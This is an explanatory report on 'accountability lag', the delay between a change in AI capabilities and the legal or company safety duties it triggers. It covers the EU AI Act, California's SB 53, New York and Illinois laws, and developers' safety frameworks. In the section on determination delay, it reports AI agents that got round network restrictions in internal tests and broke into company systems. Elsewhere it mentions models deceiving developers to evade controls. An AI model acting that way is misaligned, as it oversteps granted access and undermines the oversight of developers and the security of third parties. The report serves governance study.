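# Accountability lag in AI governance: the delay between a change in an AI system's capabilities and the duties it sets off

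## What is accountability lag, and what delays make it up?

Accountability lag is the time between a change in an AI system's capabilities and the moment when the duties meant for that change take effect. This interval was at issue in November 2026, when the AI company Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy concerning AI research doubling the pace of AI progress, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A few days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had written in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models might plausibly have crossed that threshold by mid-July.

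Accountability lag can arise because many rules for advanced AI are conditional. A safety rule often applies only once a model can do a particular dangerous thing or something has gone wrong. The company must then guard the model more closely, report to an authority or hold back a release. Conditional rules make sense because strict safeguards cost money and slow down work, and most models do not need them. But somebody has to notice that the condition has been met, and that person often works for the company that will then bear the duty.

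### The basic terms

That company is the developer, which trains the model and which EU law calls the "provider". Most of the conditional rules concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, treats them as the most capable part of a larger class, foundation models, which take a great deal of data and computation to train and can serve many different applications. Opinions differ on which models qualify as frontier models. Some laws set the boundary by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets it by capability alone and adds that it moves with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that people give a model.

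A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or policy calls for stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, testers run evaluations, in which they give the model tasks that stand in for the worrying ability and score how well it does. The testers may be the developer's own staff or an external evaluator such as METR. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the dangers their models pose.

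The trigger is the fact, date or decision that puts a duty into effect. Triggers vary considerably in how much judgement they require. A calendar date requires none, and training compute requires some arithmetic on figures the developer already holds. A capability is harder to judge because test results are only evidence about it, so the duty usually takes effect after a determination, which is a formal conclusion by a company or an authority that the facts meet the trigger. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". Where a duty has a deadline, such as a report due within a fixed number of days, the rule also needs a clock start, the event from which the days are counted. That event could be an occurrence, its discovery or a determination, and the choice can move the deadline by months.

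The lag starts when an AI system's capabilities change, which may not be when a product launches. Developers can use a new model for their own work, such as writing code or running experiments, before releasing it or without ever releasing it. During this internal deployment, the new capability is already in use, but outsiders may not know that the model exists. A system can also become more capable after training has finished. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues for assessing the complete system, including the model's memory, tools and credentials, because tools may supply functions that the model lacks.

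### Four delays

Four delays pass before a conditional duty does any good. The detection delay lasts until someone measures the ability, the determination delay until someone concludes from the measurements that the model has met the trigger, the disclosure delay until people outside the developer learn of the conclusion, and the activation delay until the safeguards start working.

Detection delay is the time between when a capability appears and when someone measures it. It can occur because nobody has tested for the capability or because the tests are too easy. METR's tests were too easy in June, when it tried Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had tried before, and METR would have needed more hard tasks to set a bound.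 It instead used other evidence, including past trends and some information from Anthropic, to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. Other measures are lagging indicators, which show a change only after it has happened. Trends in benchmark scores are an example. Zinner points out that by the time the scores reveal faster progress, researchers have already done the work behind the new models.

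Determination delay is the time during which the evidence exists but no one has drawn the conclusion from it. An incident at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, illustrates this. Between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) got round network restrictions during the company's internal training and security tests and broke into parts of its systems and those of another company, Hugging Face. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that they understood its wider significance only with an audit in July. The trigger here would be an incident rather than a level of ability, but the delay has the same form.

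Disclosure delay is the time between a developer reaching a conclusion and outsiders learning of it. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same document, which METR read, the company added that the overall speedup might plausibly exceed that factor, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Disclosure can also be partial. METR noted in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. This delay counts even when the developer's own staff know everything, because regulators cannot enforce a duty, and customers cannot rely on it, while the conclusion that triggers it stays inside the company.

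Activation delay is the time during which a duty applies but the safeguards are missing or incomplete. According to the blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content. The company then revised its past rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Because of cases like this, "take effect" in the definition of the lag has to mean that the safeguards work, not just that a policy mentions them.

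The lag is the sum of the delays:

accountability lag = detection delay + determination delay + disclosure delay + activation delay

If t₀ is the day the capability appears and t₄ is the day the safeguards work, the delays add up to t₄ − t₀, because each one begins when the one before it ends. The steps do not always come in this order. A developer may put safeguards in place before telling the public. The activation term is then negative and the total is still t₄ − t₀, but nobody outside the developer can check that the safeguards exist until the disclosure.

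Of these dates, t₀ is the hardest to establish. An evaluator typically knows that the change happened between a negative test and a later positive one, so a careful estimate of the lag is usually a range.

The lag can also be negative. A developer or legislature may impose a duty as a precaution, before any model has the ability, and if the safeguards are working before the ability arrives, t₄ falls before t₀. People may disagree for a long time about whether a particular decision came early. Anthropic's November determination looks like a precaution because it rested on what the company expected of future models, but it was late if the company's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking those models had not.

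### An invented example

Suppose a developer's newest model gains an ability on day 0 that calls for stronger safeguards. An evaluation detects the ability on day 40. The developer's staff argue over the results and decide on day 75 that the model has met the threshold for those safeguards. The company tells the regulator and the public on day 105, and the safeguards start working on day 150. Suppose also that the ability, as the evaluators measure it, doubles every 120 days across the developer's successive models. All these numbers are made up.

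| Day | What happens | Delay that ends | Length in days | Ability of the newest model (day 0 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The capability appears | – | – | 1.0 |
| 40 | An evaluation measures it | Detection | 40 | 1.3 |
| 75 | The developer makes a determination | Determination | 35 | 1.5 |
| 105 | Outsiders learn of it | Disclosure | 30 | 1.8 |
| 150 | The safeguards work | Activation | 45 | 2.4 |

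The last column assumes that ability doubles every 120 days, so after t days it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/120). After 150 days, that factor is about 2.4. The day-0 model hasn't changed, but the developer has trained successors to it, and safeguards designed for the day-0 model now have to contain models with 2.4 times its ability. The danger does not necessarily grow by the same factor. The extra ability may hardly matter in some areas, but in others it may allow a model to complete a harmful task that it would otherwise fail.

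If the same ability instead doubled every three years, it would grow by only about 10 percent in 150 days, and safeguards designed for day 0 would probably still fit. The effect of a lag therefore depends on its length relative to the doubling time. To limit growth to 10 percent when the ability doubles every 120 days, the developer would need working safeguards less than 17 days after the capability first appears, but in the example detection alone takes more than twice as long.

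*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* expresses this kind of mismatch, under the name "control lag", as an inequality:

τ(capability) < τ(response)

The left side of the inequality is the typical interval between consequential changes to deployed systems, and the right side is the time people need to assess a change and put an adequate response in place. If each doubling in the invented example counts as a consequential change, the two sides are 120 and 150 days, so the next change arrives before the response to the last one is complete. The paper notes that the inequality does not prove that safeguards fail. Existing restrictions may already cover the new ability, and a developer can postpone deployment until the response is ready. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the two quantities "time to build" and "time to check", and want laboratories to publish both so that outsiders can at least see which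 is longer.

### The pacing problem and the wider sense of the term

Accountability lag is related to an older concept in law and technology scholarship, the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), crediting earlier work by Marchant and colleagues and by Moses, describes the pacing problem as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the problem for AI, where the best systems improve significantly from month to month while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In the pacing problem the rule is missing or out of date, whereas in accountability lag the rule exists, perhaps has existed for years, but nobody has activated it. A parliament can supply a missing rule by legislating, but more legislation of the same kind doesn't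 help when nobody has checked whether an existing duty has been triggered.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the pacing problem in a similar way for robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Liu distinguishes the time until the effects of deployment become visible, the time until institutions respond to a verified signal, and the time until support reaches the workers and regions affected. Accountability lag doesn't include support for workers, but Liu's rule for when a lag ends still applies. A lag ends when an enforceable obligation changes or some other substantive step is taken, not when there are only public statements or preliminary consultations. By that standard, a company that announces it has met a threshold has ended only the disclosure delay. Liu's caution about coverage also applies to accountability lag. A sector may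 respond quickly to the deployments it can see and still be far behind if reporting reaches only a small share of all deployments.

The phrase "accountability lag" also has a wider meaning. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* uses it for the growing gap between how fast AI multiplies the decisions and actions that affect people and how fast institutions become able to govern them. The argument is that one more automated decision may take few resources, while answering for a decision takes a person with time, authority and access to the evidence. Making more decisions therefore doesn't by itself enable an organisation to explain or correct more of them. The essay's example is a claim-review system at the health insurer Cigna, which reportedly let company physicians deny claims in batches, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Patients had to file an appeal to dispute a denial.

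To measure this wider lag, the essay borrows the idea of elasticity from economics. Accountability elasticity is how far an institution's ability to explain decisions, step in, hear challenges and correct mistakes keeps up as the system does more. If use of a system rises a hundredfold and the number of people able to review its decisions only doubles, the elasticity is low and the lag is wide. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "temporal rationalization" for much the same problem, that accountability mechanisms cannot keep up with the pace at which AI systems operate and change.

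In its wider sense, accountability lag is a difference between two rates of growth. It has no start or end date, and an insurer's software can produce it as easily as a frontier model can. From here on, this report uses the term in its narrow sense, the delay between a particular change in capability and a particular duty it sets off. That delay has a start and end date, at least in principle. The wider lag can lengthen the narrow one. For example, a developer that trains models faster than it finds people to evaluate them can expect detection and determination to take longer.

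## When do legal duties on advanced AI models begin?

The main laws now in force for developers of frontier models are the European Union's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. Such rules are rare elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the EU with nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Of the twenty, only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

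Depending on the law, a duty may start when a training run passes a certain size, when a company releases a model, when its staff discover an incident or when a regulator makes a decision. Some of these events come before the model has any dangerous ability, while others come long afterwards or depend on the developer noticing an incident.

### Classification and notice under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as those from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

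Under Article 51, as published by the European Commission, a model enters the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also enters if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Since people can argue about what counts as high impact, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. This threshold is a hundred times the 10^23 operations that the Commission's *General FAQ* uses as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose.

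Under the European Commission's edition of Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". For large models, the deadline normally runs from the second of these events, because companies reserve computing capacity well before they use it. A recital in the Act's preamble notes that providers can therefore know before training ends that a model will pass the threshold. Notice may be due before the model has any abilities, in which case the lag for this duty is negative. But the provider only has to inform the Commission that a large model is coming, when nobody yet knows what it will be able to do.

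The exact deadline depends on *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which starts time periods on the working day after the event. If a provider decided on Friday 4 December 2026 to carry out a training run above the threshold, its two weeks would start on Monday 7 December and end around 21 December.

A model trained with less than 10^25 operations can also have high-impact capabilities, and its provider must then give notice too. In this case it is harder to tell when the deadline starts to run. Under Article 52, it runs from the day the model meets the condition, which could be before anyone has tested it. But Article 51 refers to capabilities "evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools", so perhaps a model meets the condition only after an evaluation. Slow testing would then postpone the deadline, whereas if the deadline runs from the capability itself,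 a provider that tests slowly may already be late. The difference may matter less for fines, because the Commission can fine a provider only for intentional or negligent breaches.

A provider can contest the classification when it gives notice. It must demonstrate that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, and the Commission must reject arguments that fall short. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the argument must rest on the model's capabilities. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

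Under the European Commission's edition of Article 101, a provider that fails to give notice on time faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 percent limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of €600 million.

### What the Commission can do first

The Commission can designate a model as presenting systemic risk on its own initiative, without waiting for a notice, using criteria that include the model's size, its benchmark results and its number of users. A provider that disagrees must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and its reasons must have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the upper tier and keep it up to date.

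A designation can also follow a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the regulators. According to the European Commission's edition of Article 90, the panel may send an alert merely because it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, which means 31 votes when every seat is filled. The alert prompts the Commission to look into the matter but does not itself put any duty on the provider.

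The European Commission can demand documents and other information from a provider under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. It sets the deadline and can fine the provider for failing to answer or for giving a wrong or incomplete answer. Under Article 92, the AI Office, which is the Commission's AI unit, can evaluate a model if the information is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. Before either kind of evaluation, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit.

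Under the implementing regulation, evaluators may get every level of access that the provider's own employees have, including access to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make it work. The Commission can also tell the provider to switch off logging that would record the evaluators' activity.

If an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission usually asks for information, then evaluates the model, then demands measures, and the articles set no time limit for the whole process. An authority that can act without waiting for the developer can remove the part of the determination delay caused by the developer's reluctance, but it adds some delay of its own.

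The implementing regulation provides interim measures for urgent cases. Before opening formal proceedings, the Commission may keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs at least a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, so a dangerous new ability is not enough by itself, even for the fastest of these tools.

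Fines come much later. Before imposing one, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and give the provider at least 21 days to respond in writing. It can impose a fine up to five years after the breach, and each investigative step restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. If a breach continues, the period starts only when the breach ends, so a provider cannot use up the time limit by hiding a model for a few years.

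### The Code of Practice's deadlines

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but only the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. Signing the Code is voluntary, and a provider can show compliance by other adequate means, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

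Under the July 2025 version of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a signatory must give the AI Office a model report by the time it places a model on the EU market. The report describes the model, its evaluations and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risks acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith may send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. It must update the report when it has grounds to believe that its reasons no longer hold. For its most capable models on the market, it must in most cases send an update at least every six months.

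The provider picks the release date, so it knows in advance when the first report is due. But the duty to update when the reasons no longer hold depends on the provider recognising that its own argument has failed. The six-month update is meant for cases where the provider doesn't recognise this.

Incident deadlines under the Code depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
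- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

The count of days starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The signatory must then provide an update at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

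A deadline that runs from a company's awareness of an incident has an imprecise start. OpenAI's engineers saw some of its agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only in July. A five-day period would have run out in May or early June if seeing the traffic counts as awareness, but would have started about two months later if awareness requires understanding. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that OpenAI did notify the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act.

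### Start dates and enforcement in the EU

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them took effect a year later. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. It still regards these dialogues as its first tool and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

Article 111 of the EU AI Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Providers therefore get two years for a model released on 1 August 2025 and no grace period for one released a day later. For the older models, the grace period adds up to two years of activation delay, however quickly anyone measures their capabilities.

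In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU's AI Act. It postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which are defined by their use rather than their capabilities. Systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The lawmakers explained that the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. The delay therefore came from the regulators' own preparations, since nobody disputed what triggered the duties.

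The Digital Omnibus did not change the duties on frontier models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, notes that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force and added two prohibited practices. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the 10^25 presumption and the two-week notice. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the amendment also made the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built by the same provider as their underlying model.

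The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, only three weeks after its new powers took effect (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the requests covered safety, cybersecurity and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

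Since then the Commission has mostly warned and asked questions. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. No designation or fine appears to have become public by early December.

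### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and to companies that have started a training run they intend to take past 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. This revenue test can also delay a duty: a company that passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large developer on 1 January 2027, regardless of what its models can do before then. A company with a very capable model but few customers may stay below the threshold for years.

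Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), the framework must cover, among other things, how the company defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

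SB 53 therefore sets no capability threshold. The developer writes the threshold, tests its models against it and decides whether they have reached it. The attorney general can then sue a developer that fails to comply with its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly but reasonably denies having crossed its threshold has probably not broken that rule.

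Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include its assessments of catastrophic risk. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model internal does not have to publish this report.

Large developers must still send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer states in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public.

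Under Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The committee's synopsis loosely describes the 15 days as running from the incident itself. If an incident happened on 1 March and the company discovered it on 1 June, the report would be due on 16 June under the statute and on 16 March under the synopsis.

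The definition of an incident delays the start of the clock further. Unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The only category that doesn't require harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Legislators narrowed the list while the bill was in progress.

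In California, each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the attorney general can bring the case. For a company just large enough to count as a large developer, that is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Unlike the EU's 3 percent limit, California's maximum doesn't rise with a company's revenue.

SB 53 gives no state agency a power like the Commission's to designate or test a particular model. From January 2027, the state's technology department will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by imposing safety duties before training began, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

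Little is public about how the reporting duties have worked so far. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services is not required to produce its first anonymised summary of them before 1 January 2027.

### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The bill the legislature had passed was stricter than California's law. It barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul objected that it imposed broad duties without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements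 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, aligned the act with California's law.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) describes two tiers of duties like California's, with the heaviest on large developers. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the dividing line is $500 million in revenue, as in California. The maximum penalties announced with the agreement were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

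A developer in New York has 72 hours after identifying a safety incident to notify the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. California allows 15 days. Both periods start when the developer identifies the incident, so the shorter limit speeds up disclosure but not detection. New York also gives its Department of Financial Services wide power to make rules and enforce the act, so the department can adjust some details without waiting for the legislature.

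Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require an independent third party to audit large developers' compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill the legislature passed also requires reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* (2026).

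In Illinois, disclosure to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027, and the safety framework and audit requirements begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Penalties have the same limits as New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit may find that a developer should have made a determination months earlier, but it is less suited to finding this while the determination still matters, because models now change so quickly.

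The federal government has opposed state laws of this kind but has not displaced them so far. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. To displace one, the administration would need an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

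In July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described the three state laws as essentially a national framework in the absence of federal action. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still treated California's law as operating and advised on how to implement it. If federal incident rules are at least as strict as California's, the state's Office of Emergency Services can designate them, and a developer that follows them then counts as complying with the state's incident rules.

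In September 2026, U.S. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. At the maximum rate, the penalty for one violation would reach California's maximum after four days. A daily penalty gives a developer that is already late a reason to report sooner, which a single capped penalty may not do.

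### Which triggers depend on the developer?

Calendar dates, training compute, revenue and release dates are objective triggers for legal duties. A developer can know them in advance, so it can plan for them and can't easily claim that it didn't notice. But none of them measures what a model can do, so a duty may start on schedule and still be too early or too late for the capability it was meant to address.

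Other triggers depend on what the developer knows or concludes. Deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers or identifies it. The thresholds in a Californian safety framework apply when the developer judges that a model has reached them. In both cases the statutory deadline covers only the last part of the delay, and a developer that looks less carefully gets more time before its duties begin.

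Only the EU lets an authority act first against a particular model. Even there, the Commission has to know about the model to act, and much of its information comes from providers' notices and reports.

Legal duties for the same model can begin far apart in time, as an invented example shows. Suppose a large developer decides on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations 60 days before it begins. The run takes 100 days at a constant rate. The company starts using the model internally on day 100, when training ends, and releases it on day 200.

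The EU notice is due around day −46. Training passes the EU's threshold on day 5 and California's on day 50. If the developer assesses the risks of internal use on day 100, just after sending California a quarterly summary, the state receives the new assessment around day 190. The public transparency report follows on day 200. The model has most of its abilities by about day 100, almost five months after the EU learned that a large model was coming and more than three months before Californians receive an account of what it can do.

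The table lists the main duties. For the EU, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Duty | Trigger | Who decides that the trigger has occurred | Clock start and deadline | Consequence of being late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: notice of a model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | Provider, subject to the Commission | Two weeks from meeting the condition, or from knowing that the model will | Fine; the Commission can designate the model itself |
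| EU: systemic-risk duties after designation | Commission decision, sometimes after an alert from the scientific panel | Commission | The decision | Fine; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| EU: information or access to a model | Commission request | Commission | Deadline set in the request | Fine |
| EU Code of Practice: model report | Placing a model on the market | Provider, by choosing the date | By release; up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Fine if the provider has breached the Act |
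| EU Code of Practice: serious incident | Harm of a listed kind involving the model | Provider | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Fine if the provider has breached the Act |
| California: stronger safeguards under the company's framework | Capability threshold that the company has set | Developer | As the framework provides | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Developer, by choosing the date | By deployment | Up to $1 million per violation |
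| California: summary of internal-use risk | An assessment by a large developer | Developer | Every three months or another reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California: critical safety incident | Mostly actual harm | Developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if it discovers imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027: safety incident | A qualifying incident | Developer | 72 hours from identifying it | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
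| Illinois, from 2027: safety incident | A qualifying incident | Developer | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, from 2028: independent audit | Calendar, for large developers | Nobody needs to | Every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

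## When do AI companies' own safety commitments begin?

California makes large developers follow their own safety frameworks, so the wording of a company document can determine when a legal duty starts. These frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability threshold. A company might promise that once a model can help a science student make a known biological weapon, the company will screen the model's conversations for weapons questions and protect the model's weights from theft.

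Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had wanted a way to deal with risks that did not exist yet but might emerge quickly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

### Who decides, and how often?

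Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) appeared in April 2026.

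OpenAI has two threshold levels. A model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels and has added lower ones, called tracked capability levels, for less severe risks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the determination | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |
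| How often the company assesses models | Every three to six months, plus extra analyses for some new models | Before each deployment that the framework covers | Before the first external release of a new frontier model, and again after material gains |
| Whether outsiders can compel or contest a determination | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can require an external review | No | No |
| Who can rewrite a threshold | The board, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

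Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews test results and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company's leadership appoints the group and can decide without it, but the board can reverse the leadership's decision. Google DeepMind doesn't name the body that decides. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, welcomes the stronger security standard but criticises the governance section as thin and the outside accountability as limited.

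A testing schedule based on releases works less well for models that a company does not release. OpenAI's framework covers an internal model if it is an agent that substantially advances the frontier, or if the company's forecasts suggest a severe risk during development. Google DeepMind tests models during development "as appropriate", but it promises a full assessment only before the first external release. It can give a small group of trusted testers access without that assessment if its governance function accepts the remaining risk.

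Anthropic publishes risk reports at least every six months, and each describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after that date may therefore not appear in a risk report for about seven months, because the current report can take 30 days to come out and the next can take up to six months more. But if Anthropic determines that the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model.

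No regulator, customer or external evaluator can overturn a determination under any of the three frameworks. OpenAI works with outside testers if it thinks a model needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. Google DeepMind involves outside experts "as needed". At Anthropic, the Trust can bring in reviewers who may publicly disagree with the company, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually make the final decision.

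All three companies can change a threshold before a model reaches it. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't have to give advance notice. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn that a model is getting close. When a model sets off an alert, the company may move the alert threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable.

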